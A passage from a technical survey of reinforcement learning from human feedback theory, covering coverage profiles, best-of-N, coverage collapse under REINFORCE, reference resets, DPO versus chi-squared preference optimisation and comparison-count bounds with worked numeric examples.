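A good coverage profile is enough for best-of-N to nearly match the target policy's average reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues show that if Cov_M is at most one half, 2M·log(1/ε) draws bring the average reward to within Cov_M + ε of the target policy's. For example, if Cov_100 is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, about 920 draws bring it to within 0.06.

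Good coverage is also necessary, in a weaker sense. For every N, there is some reward for which best-of-N falls short of the target policy by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a reward of 1 for the poorly covered responses and 0 for all others. In the example, only opening lines would receive a reward. The target policy's average reward would be 0.05, while that of best-of-50 would be about 0.0005. Poor coverage of opening lines would do no harm if people cared only about gentle advice, but a developer who doesn't know in advance what people will reward cannot rely on that.

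### Why cross-entropy can mislead

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to real text. Apart from a constant that depends only on the data, it equals the KL divergence of the data distribution from the model. A low value does imply some coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL/(log N − 1)

KL adds up over the length of a text, so a model that is off by only 0.01 nats per token is off by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. N would then have to be about 10⁴⁴ for the bound on Cov_N to fall to 10%.

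Coverage can be much better than this, because KL averages the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) and a few extreme responses can dominate that average, while the coverage profile measures how often the log-ratio is large. In the table above, the KL divergence of the target from the starting model is 1.7 nats. If the starting model gave opening lines with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 0.001%, the divergence would rise to 5.7 nats. Cov_100 would still be 5%, and best-of-100 would hardly change, since it almost never finds an opening line in either case.

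Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence from the data fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted the success of best-of-N better than KL did. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the texts, while the coverage profile did not.

The paper's main theorem helps to explain why. It assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly. Under that assumption, for a simplified language model with d adjustable parameters and n training texts, Cov_N shrinks roughly as d/n and barely depends on the length of the texts. The coverage principle is that learning to predict the next token also produces good coverage of the training data, even when the KL divergence is large.

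A model can cover its training data well and still never produce the behaviour a developer wants. Suppose one text in 1,000 shows some behaviour and the model trains on 500 texts. There is a 61% chance that none of them shows it. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the behaviour probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.1%, because the model covers everything else. That is excellent for most purposes, but a developer who wants exactly this behaviour will never find it with best-of-N.

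In general, nobody can compute the coverage profile, because it depends on the true probabilities of the data. Response coverage is easier to estimate when a program can check answers, because a developer can sample responses and count the correct ones.

### Coverage can collapse during training

Best-of-N always samples from the starting model, so it only needs that model to have good coverage. Reinforcement learning changes the model it samples from, and Huang and colleagues prove that the model's coverage can become exponentially worse during training, even as the average reward rises.

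The theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build. Picture a model with one adjustable score, or logit, for each response, where raising a logit raises that response's probability. Leaving out the KL penalty, one exact step of REINFORCE is

change in the logit of y = α·π(y)·(r(y) − average reward)

where α is the learning rate. The factor π(y) is there because the method learns about a response only as often as the model produces it. A rare response therefore moves slowly, however good it is.

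In the paper's demonstration, the best response has a reward of 1, the runner-up 0.8, and 100 others 0. The best response starts with probability 1/16 and the runner-up with 1/3, so the average reward is 0.33. With α = 1, the first step raises the logit of the best response by 0.042 and that of the runner-up by 0.157. The runner-up gains more because the model produces it over five times as often. The odds of the best response against the runner-up fall by 11% in this step.

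While the worthless responses are common, both good responses gain probability from them, and the runner-up gains faster. Once the worthless responses have almost gone, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the runner-up stops gaining. The best response then starts to catch up, but its steps are proportional to its probability, which has become tiny. If that probability has fallen to 0.001, the recovery takes about 2,500 steps. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress and then a long plateau.

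The theorem uses a similar construction with a much smaller reward gap. For any ε up to 1/64, the best response has reward 1 and starting probability 1/6, and the runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and starting probability 1/3. At least 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half. Response coverage is therefore 6 at the start, and 26 draws of best-of-N miss the best response less than 1% of the time. REINFORCE uses exact gradients, so sampling noise plays no part, and the result holds for any penalty strength. To get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, training must first pass through a policy whose response coverage is at least exp(1/(4√ε))/7. The number of steps is at least

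exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630·α·√ε)

At α = 0.2, the largest learning rate the theorem allows, the bound is about 680 steps for ε = 0.001 and 57 billion for ε = 0.0001.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this, even though it discourages the model from abandoning a response that was common at the start. In this construction, the penalised optimum lies within ε of the maximum reward only if β is at most about 2.2ε. With ε = 0.0001, even a response that has become a million times rarer gets a bonus of only about 0.003 from the penalty. REINFORCE also multiplies this bonus by the response's tiny probability, as it does the reward.

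The theorem matters less in practice than the word "exponential" suggests. A policy that always gives the runner-up is only 3ε below the maximum reward, so the 57 billion steps improve the reward by only about 0.0002. When ε is as large as 0.01, the bound is less than one step. The construction also gives each response its own logit, while a real language model shares parameters across responses, which could make collapse milder or worse. The demonstration is more worrying in practice because its runner-up earns a fifth less reward than the best response, and REINFORCE needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

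### Resetting the reference model

Huang and colleagues show that updating the reference model between rounds of training avoids the collapse. Each round maximises the reward with a KL penalty towards the current reference model, and the resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

If each round reaches its exact optimum, the result is easy to write down. The first round multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β), up to normalisation. The second round multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k rounds,

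π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β)

The ceiling on the growth of a behaviour's odds therefore rises from exp(R/β) to exp(kR/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a behaviour that earns the full reward while everything else earns nothing would spread like this:

| Starting probability | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
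| one in a billion | 0.002% | 33% | 99.99% |
| one in a trillion | 0.000002% | 0.05% | 91% |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One round with penalty strength β/k would give the same policy, so in principle a weaker penalty can reach any policy that exact resets can. Resets make the optimum easier to reach because each round has a strong penalty and a nearby target, which keeps the model from moving far enough to lose its coverage. An exact round also never makes the best responses rarer, because the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the largest factor.

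In the demonstration, with a fixed reference model, β had to be about 0.04 for the optimum to reach a reward of 0.99. The version with resets used a β of 1.28, about 30 times as large. Without resets, the best possible average reward at that penalty would be 0.47. Training reached 0.99 after 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps with a reset every 10.

Real training never solves a round exactly, and errors can build up from one round to the next. The paper's main positive theorem allows for these errors. If each of T rounds ends close enough to its target, the final policy is within β·log(2C)/T of the maximum reward, and on most prompts every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. This condition is strict. For C = 6 and 100 rounds, each policy must be within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its target. The paper proves that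 simplified versions of PPO and GRPO can meet the condition in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with C and 1/ε, but the proof assumes a model that learns weights on fixed features. The paper also notes that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, far fewer than the theory recommends.

Some developers already reset the reference model. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the Kimi models, whose training measures each update against the most recent policy. By the same reasoning, they expect DPO to be prone to collapse if it samples new responses but keeps the original reference model, although the theorem covers only REINFORCE.

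When the reward is learned from preferences, each reset lets the policy drift further from the responses that the learned reward can score accurately. Training for DeepSeekMath, an earlier DeepSeek model, paired resets with retraining of the reward model, which can keep the reward accurate as the policy changes.

### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Experimenters have debated a similar question about models that solve mathematics and programming problems. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that the trained models did much better with one attempt, but their advantage often disappeared when both models had many attempts. This suggests that training mostly makes solutions the starting model could already produce more frequent.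 For example, if training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 20% to 90%, the difference is large at k = 1, but at k = 50 both versions almost always succeed.

A standard language model gives every possible text some positive probability, so any change from training is a reweighting. This makes the claim that reinforcement learning "only amplifies" hard to refute if taken literally. Even raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 99.8% would count as amplification, although a few hundred samples from the original model would almost certainly have missed it. It is more useful to ask whether training can reach solutions that are too rare to sample.

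Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing the starting probability directly. The target was a famous line from the film *Forrest Gump*. The researchers took four models and made two altered versions of each. They fine-tuned one version on a mixture of film quotations in which a fifth of the examples were the target line, and they trained the other to avoid the line. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward only if the exact line appeared, with a deduction for extra text. The table shows how often each model produced the line in 10,000 samples:

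| Model | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Fine-tuned on the line, before | Fine-tuned on the line, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

All four models that had learned to avoid the line stayed at 0%. Comparisons between rows mix the effect of the starting probability with the effect of the model's size. Comparisons within a row don't mix these effects, and they show the same pattern. In the clearest case, Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning achieved nothing on its own, but a little imitation made the line common enough for reinforcement learning to succeed.

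Rare sampling is a more likely cause of these failures than a KL penalty of ordinary size. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the exact optimum for a line that starts at 0.48% is 99%, but Qwen3-1.7B reached only 10%. The model produced the line about once in 200 attempts, so most updates probably contained little or no useful signal. A model that never produces the line in 10,000 samples could still have a probability of up to about 0.03% of producing it.

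### Partial credit

The models learned more when the reward gave credit for getting closer to the target. Clay and colleagues repeated the film-line experiment with a reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target. Unaltered Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%.

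The researchers also tried a problem from AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two lines with 67 and 51 solutions. Both lines contain (0, 0), so the answer is 117 rather than 118. A second language model graded each attempt against a list of five steps and awarded up to 0.6 for completing them, with later steps worth more. The correct answer earned 1, and an answer of 118 earned 0.6.

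| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unaltered | Fine-tuned on the answer | Trained to avoid the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Reward for the correct answer only | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Reward for steps as well | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself, and that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour the starting model almost never produces. The jump from 3.9% to 92.2% is good evidence that partial credit helps. It is weaker evidence that training can teach such rare behaviour, because a model that solves a problem once in 26 attempts already produces the behaviour reasonably often. Qwen2-7B started from a similar rate on the film line and reached 99.9% without partial credit, so the starting rate alone does not determine the outcome.

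The cases that began at zero are a better test of the claim, and they failed. Qwen3-8B never produced the film line under either reward. On the AIME problem, the model that had learned to avoid the answer gradually raised its average reward to about 0.6 but never gave the correct answer in 128 samples. An attempt earns 0.6 for completing all five steps with the wrong final answer, or for answering 118. Partial credit apparently taught this model much of the method, but not how to reach the correct answer. The AIME result comes from a single problem, which the model also trained on, so it is weak evidence about mathematical ability in general.

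To isolate amplification, Clay and colleagues gave responses random scores between 0 and 1, so the reward carried no information. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests, as earlier work had found. OLMo 3, another open model, fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They attribute this to random rewards reinforcing whatever a model already tends to do, which helps only if those tendencies are good. An exact policy gradient would not change the model here, because every response has the same average reward, so the changes must come from sampling noise or details of the algorithm.

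### Having the skills but not the solution

A model might be able to carry out every step of a solution yet never produce the complete solution. Qu calls such a model composition-limited and tested whether reinforcement learning can join the steps. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 41592 becomes 15924. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 41592 becomes 71592. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both kinds, and the model is rewarded only if every step is right.

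Three small models learned both operations separately, with near-perfect accuracy, but saw no mixed sequences. None of them solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B still solved none, but Gemma-3-1B solved 48% on a single attempt. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning. These few successes among 128,000 attempts seem to have been enough to start the improvement, even though Gemma had solved no test problems.

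Examples of complete solutions made a large difference. After 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. After 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 19% to 87%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) also rose, from 53% to 97%, so it learned to solve many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. This goes beyond the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported, at least for this number of attempts.

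These results suggest that each side of the dispute is right about some cases. When a model already solves most problems occasionally, training mainly improves its first attempt. When successes are rare but reachable, training can help the model solve many more problems in a realistic number of attempts. When successes never occur, training usually fails. Qu hoped that testing the separate skills would help predict which case applies, but concedes that the experiments do not show that it improves on predictions from the rate of complete solutions alone. The models and the task are also very simple.

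### What carries over to preference feedback

The rewards in these experiments came from string matching, answer checks and a judge model with a fixed list of steps, not from human comparisons. The sampling problem still applies to PPO or GRPO with a learned reward, because both learn only from responses that the model produces.

One advantage of comparisons is that a person can write the rare response, so the model need not produce it. DPO then raises that response's probability relative to the rejected one, with a weight that doesn't shrink when the response is rare. Suppose people prefer a one-in-a-million response to every alternative 80% of the time, or with odds of 4 to 1, and the alternatives are equally good. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the response's odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and gives it roughly half the time. In practice DPO may fall well short of this. Ren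 and Sutherland (2025), cited by Clay and colleagues, found that DPO tends to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely.

A learned reward also gives partial credit, so it could work like the stepwise reward on the AIME problem. It might score a mostly blunt answer with one kind sentence slightly higher than a purely blunt one, and training could then move the model towards warmth through small changes that already appear in some of its responses. This works only if the learned reward ranks the intermediate responses correctly, which it has to learn from comparisons that include them.

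## How many comparisons are needed, and which responses must they cover?

A learned reward can guide training only if it is accurate for the responses that training makes common. Suppose a developer draws pairs of responses from the reference model for people to compare, and one response has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so the probability that it misses this one is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. If it does, the learned reward for that response is a guess based on other responses.

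Seeing the response once doesn't help much either. If people prefer it to a common alternative 73% of the time, estimating the reward gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 votes. The response appears in about one comparison in 5,000, so collecting those votes would take about 2.5 million comparisons.

Developers avoid such numbers because a neural network extrapolates from one response to another. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses whose features place the second exactly halfway between the first and the third. If the reward is linear in these features, it changes as much from the second to the third as from the first to the second. If people compare only the first two and their preferences put the second's reward 1 higher, the third's reward must be another 1 higher, although nobody has judged it. If all three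 start with equal probability and β = 1, DPO moves them to 9%, 24% and 67%. The second response becomes rarer even though people preferred it to the first, and experimenters also see preferred responses become rarer in real DPO training. That is the right outcome in this example because the extrapolation is correct, but DPO would promote an untested response in the same way if the extrapolation were wrong.

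### Data coverage

Data coverage describes how well the preference data represent the responses of a policy π. When the data come from the reference model, Huang and colleagues, whose chi-squared penalty appeared earlier, measure it by

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

averaged over prompts. The smallest possible value is 1, for the reference model itself, and large values mean poor coverage. For the nervous speaker, a policy that gives the warm response 65% of the time has C = 2.3, and one that always gives it has C = 5. A policy that always gives a one-in-10,000 response has C = 10,000.

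The coefficient limits how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error in the learned reward and s² its mean square over responses from the reference model. With w = π/π_ref, the average absolute error under the new policy is E_ref[w·|e|]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(E_ref[w²]·s²), and E_ref[w²] equals C(π). So

average error under π ≤ √C(π) · s

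If s is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for the policy that always gives the warm response. For the policy with C = 10,000, the bound is 10, which is useless when rewards differ by about 1.

Guarantees differ mainly in which policies must have a small C. Under single-policy coverage, the data need to cover only one good policy, which the theorem uses as the benchmark for the trained model. All-policy coverage requires a small C for every policy that training could produce, which is far more demanding because the data must represent bad responses as well as good ones.

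### Pessimism

Pessimism means judging each response by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.8 with a margin of error of 0.2, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with a margin of 1.4. The second response has the higher estimate, but a pessimistic method compares the lower ends, 0.6 and 0.1, and picks the first.

Pessimism makes single-policy coverage sufficient. Let u(π) be the margin of error for the estimated average reward of a policy π, and let training choose the policy with the highest pessimistic score, which is the estimate minus the margin. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the pessimistic score of any other policy π′, which in turn is at least the true reward of π′ minus 2u(π′). The chosen policy therefore falls short of π′ by at most 2u(π′), whatever its own margin.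 Without pessimism, the shortfall can be as large as u(π′) plus the chosen policy's margin, which might be very large because training favours responses whose rewards are overestimated.

Pessimistic algorithms pass over excellent responses that the data barely cover. They are also hard to apply to language models, because nobody has an efficient and reliable way to compute a large neural network's margin of error for every possible text. Song and colleagues set aside an earlier pessimistic algorithm for preference learning because it was computationally intractable.

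### What fresh samples add

DPO and PPO need different coverage, although neither computes margins of error. Song and colleagues compare them when both learn from one fixed set of comparisons. PPO also generates fresh samples, but the learned reward scores them, so neither method gets new human labels.

The DPO loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of compared responses. If the data contain only two responses, a policy can keep the right ratio between them and still give most of its probability to a third. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if DPO's implied reward is nearly correct for responses from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, and the implied reward is too low by 0.01 for each. With β = 0.1, each gets exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of its ideal probability, and the missing 9.5% can go to a response that the reference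 model never gives. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity.

The infinity is an artefact of the example, since a real language model gives every text some probability. If the third response started at one in a trillion, raising it to 9.5% would add about 2.4 nats to the KL divergence, a penalty of only 0.24 at β = 0.1. The more practical worry is that 9.5% of answers would be a response that nobody has judged.

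Song and colleagues require global coverage for DPO to be safe from this, meaning a limit on the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) for every policy and every response. If the limit is C_all and the mean squared reward error is s², DPO's shortfall in the penalised objective is at most of order C_all·s. No language model comes close to useful global coverage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the least likely 50-token text has probability at most 10⁻²³⁵, so C_all is at least 10²³⁵.

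KL-penalised training on fresh samples replaces C_all with C_KL, the largest ratio among policies within R/β nats of the reference model π_ref, where R is the range of the learned reward. Policies farther away do not matter because of the earlier ceiling on KL divergence. The shortfall, again measured in the penalised objective, is of order C_KL·s.

C_KL can still be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the ball has a radius of 10 nats. It includes a policy that gives a one-in-a-trillion response a third of the time, multiplying that response's probability by over 300 billion. The exact optimum cannot do this, because the tilt multiplies any probability by at most exp(R/β), about 22,000. That number can replace C_KL if the true reward also has a range of at most 1.

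This difference between PPO and DPO depends on the learned reward having a limited range. If a reward network gave an unseen response an enormous score, PPO would fail on the same example as DPO. Developers commonly clip or normalise the rewards that PPO receives, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural limit.

Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty, measured on fresh, unlabelled samples, to DPO. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, adding the penalty raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4% and that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5%. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 nats for the larger. The hybrid still won less often than PPO had in earlier experiments, but it needs no separate reward model.

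### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The KL penalty limits how far a model moves, but it doesn't account for how uncertain the reward is. Suppose training moves 1% of the probability onto a response that originally had a one-in-a-million chance. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C rises from 1 to 101, so the possible reward error grows about tenfold.

The chi-squared divergence fits the problem better because it equals C(π) − 1. For any positive β, the error bound from above satisfies

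√C(π) · s ≤ β·C(π)/2 + s²/(2β)

Only the first term on the right depends on the policy, so a penalty of β·C(π)/2 covers the part of the margin of error that varies between policies. Training with this penalty gives the benefit of pessimism without the need to compute any margins.

Huang and colleagues use this penalty in chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), their modified version of DPO. χPO replaces DPO's implied reward of β·log w, where w = π/π_ref, with β·(w + log w), and clips the difference in implied reward between the two responses.

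In a simplified case from the paper, a developer has 1,000 comparisons. The reference model gives a safe response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with a probability of 1 in 2,000. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. All other responses have a reward of 0. There is a 14% chance that the comparisons include neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then be higher for the wrong one. If it is, exact DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and the safe one 4%. With the same β and fitted reward, χPO gives the safe response 99.4% of the time.

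As in the example with three responses, DPO makes every response in the data rarer, but this time the extrapolation is wrong. A stronger KL penalty helps, but even at β = 0.14, roughly the best value for DPO in this case, the average true reward is 0.03 below that of always giving the safe response. For χPO at β = 0.05, the gap is 0.003. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that, in general, no choice of β lets DPO match χPO's guarantee. They also prove that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, which several earlier papers proposed as a form of pessimism, does not fix the problem for realistic classes of models.

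Their main theorem concerns the true reward, with no KL penalty subtracted. Leaving out constants, with n comparisons, χPO falls short of a policy π′ by at most

V · exp(2·R_max) · √(C(π′)·log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here R_max is the range of the true reward, |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. V bounds the differences between implied rewards and can be as small as 2·R_max. Getting within ε of π′ therefore requires a number of comparisons that grows as V²·exp(4·R_max)·C(π′)·log|Π|/ε².

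The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward has a known, finite range.
- Both responses in every pair are independent draws from the reference model.
- The class of policies contains the exact optimum of the chi-squared objective.
- Training finds the policy that fits the comparisons best.
- The developer chooses β to suit C(π′), which is unknown in practice. A β chosen without this knowledge still gives a guarantee, but with C(π′)² in place of C(π′).

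With C = 5, ε = 0.1, 1,000 candidate policies and a 5% risk of failure, C·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² is about 5,000. The other factors raise this to about 1.1 million when R_max = 1 and nearly three trillion when R_max = 4. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose the better response 98.2% of the time when the reward gap is 4 and 99.3% when it is 5. Telling such similar rates apart takes many votes. Estimating a gap of 4 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,700 votes, compared with 400 for two equally good responses.

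The class size makes the theorem even less practical to apply literally. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, log|Π| is about 11 billion. The theorem shows how the number of comparisons grows with coverage and accuracy, but developers can't use it to calculate how many labels to buy.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline:

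| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is clearly more robust to long training and a small β. But the same β means a stronger total penalty in χPO, since it adds the chi-squared term to the KL term. Comparing each method at its best setting in the table is fairer, and there the difference of 0.7 points is within the noise. For a developer who tunes β and stops early, these results show little benefit in final quality, though χPO makes tuning mistakes much less costly.

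### Why the penalised objective is easier to learn

Many recent theorems guarantee that the number of comparisons grows only as 1/ε, where ε is the shortfall in the penalised objective, E[r] − β·KL, compared with the tilted distribution for the true reward. This rate is not directly comparable with the 1/ε² for χPO, where ε has a different meaning.

Small reward errors matter less under this objective. For the nervous speaker with β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the warm response 65% of the time. If the learned reward gap is 1.1 instead of 1, the policy gives it 69% of the time, and the objective falls 0.0022 below its maximum. Doubling the error to 0.2 increases this loss to 0.0083, nearly four times as much. The loss grows with the square of the error because the objective is flat near its maximum. The squared error of a reward fitted to n comparisons typically falls as 1/n, so the loss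 falls as 1/(βn).

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed. When ε is small enough, the paper's algorithm needs a number proportional to 1/(βε). On some problems, every algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/(βε) or 1/ε², whichever is smaller. The faster rate, 1/(βε), therefore applies only when ε is below about β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, 1/(βε) is 10,000 and 1/ε² is a million. Both bounds also include the logarithm of the number of distinguishably different rewards in the class.

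A guarantee for the penalised objective implies a weaker one for the true reward. Suppose the best response has probability p under the reference model. A policy that always gives this response incurs a penalty of β·log(1/p), so a policy within ε of the penalised optimum is only guaranteed to be within ε + β·log(1/p) of the highest true reward. For the nervous speaker at β = 0.1, the second term is 0.16, and extra comparisons do not reduce it. To bring it down to ε, a developer has to set β to ε/log(1/p). Then 1/(βε) becomes log(1/p)/ε², which is the slower 1/ε² rate again.

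### Asking for new comparisons during training

Zhao and colleagues get their 1/(βε) rate from an algorithm that collects labels twice. People first compare responses from the reference model, and the developer fits a rough reward and trains an intermediate policy against it. People then compare this policy's responses, and the developer refits the reward on all the data. This suits human labelling because people do not have to judge responses while the model is updating.

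The first batch needs about D²/β² comparisons, where D² measures how much two candidate rewards can disagree on a single response, relative to their average squared disagreement under the reference model. This batch makes the reward accurate to within about β everywhere, which keeps the intermediate policy's probabilities within a constant factor of the final policy's. So the second batch covers the final policy well, and needs about 1/(βε) comparisons.

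Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons needed for precision rather than multiplying it. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each batch needs about 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 in total. A bound that multiplied 1/(βε) by a coverage coefficient of 100 would give a million. All these counts leave out the class size and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, as in the χPO theorem. The proof also assumes that the class contains the true reward and that training reaches each exact optimum.

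Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that on the order of 1/ε comparisons can suffice without a second batch or any pessimism. Their offline method fits a reward to a fixed set of comparisons and uses the resulting tilted distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tilt can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β), so data from the reference model cover every possible optimum to some degree.

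When β is small, that degree is very low. The number of comparisons in the theorem includes a factor of exp(2/β + 1), which is about 20 at β = 1 but about 1.3 billion at β = 0.1. The paper's simulations used β = 1, six possible responses and new labels every round. The greedy method did slightly worse in these simulations than methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses, but its total loss grew at about the same rate. Wu and colleagues prove that in this online setting the total loss over T rounds grows only as log T. Their result is also for the penalised objective and includes a factor of exp(1/β).

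*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO with repeated labelling. In each round, the current policy produces pairs of responses, a judge compares them, and DPO updates the policy. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the penalised optimum. Its responses then cover that optimum better, so the next batch is more informative and the policy improves again.

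The theorem measures the distance between the trained policy's parameters and those of the penalised optimum. Let R be the size of the region of possible parameters, and let C be the worst coverage of the optimum by any policy within distance R of it. In a hard case that the paper constructs, any offline method, which uses only comparisons from the reference model, needs about C/ε² of them to get within distance ε. On-policy DPO needs about R²/ε² or C·log(R/ε), whichever is larger. For R = 10, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give a million comparisons for the offline method and about 46,000 for on-policy DPO.

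Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation because coverage now multiplies log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε². The 1/ε² term remains, so for very small ε the reduction levels off at a factor of C/R², which is 100 in this example. The result is consistent with the 1/ε rate for the penalised objective, because the loss in that objective grows with the square of the distance between the parameters.

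Even with on-policy collection, the first batch needs about C comparisons. Kim and colleagues show that deliberately chosen responses can avoid this requirement. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen in advance so that their features vary in every direction that matters to the reward. Two rounds are then enough, with about d·R²/ε² comparisons for d features, and this number doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient.

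This choice of responses to compare depends on knowing the right features. The theorems cover models that learn only weights on fixed features, but a real language model also learns the features themselves. The theorems also assume that the judge's choices follow the true reward. Human labels are slow to collect, so on-policy methods often use another AI model as the judge, and training then converges to that model's preferences.

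### Finding the best response

A developer may not need the whole tilted distribution. In best-of-N, for example, the reward only has to rank the best response first. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies the expected loss in true reward from always choosing the response with the highest learned reward. Under certain conditions, the number of comparisons needed to bring this loss below ε grows only as log(1/ε).

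The nervous speaker example shows why ranking two responses is easier than estimating the reward gap between them. If each person prefers the warm response with probability 0.73, a majority of 11 voters picks the wrong response about 5% of the time. With 101 voters, the chance falls to about one in two million. But 101 votes still leave a standard error of 0.22 on the reward gap, and the tilted distribution depends on that gap.

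The most demanding condition is that the best response must beat every other possible response by a fixed margin, for every reward in the class. Kang interprets this margin as a gap between candidates that people can reliably tell apart. The condition fails if every possible text is a candidate, because changing one unimportant word in the best response usually gives another that is almost as good. The logarithmic rate is therefore more convincing for a short list of distinct answers than for open-ended writing. The constants in the theorem can also be large when the best response is rare in the data.

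The next table compares these results, leaving out constants, class sizes and factors that depend only on the range of the reward. The entries for Song and colleagues' bounds assume that the squared reward error falls as 1/n.

| Result | New labels during training? | What ε measures | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, DPO | No | Penalised objective | C_all²/ε² |
| Song and colleagues, fresh samples | No | Penalised objective | C_KL²/ε² |
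| Huang and colleagues, χPO | No | True reward | C(π′)/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues | One more batch | Penalised objective | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
| Wu and colleagues, offline | No | Penalised objective | exp(2/β)/(βε) |
| Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO | Every round | Distance from the penalised optimum | larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε) |
| Kang, offline | No | True reward of the top-ranked response | log(1/ε) |

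### When the model cannot represent the answer

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the model class contains the right reward or the right policy. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens when it doesn't. The question is realistic, since the OpenAI project described earlier trained a policy with 175 billion parameters against a reward model with only six billion. Their main comparison assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which leaves only the limits of the two classes, and it measures success by the penalised objective:

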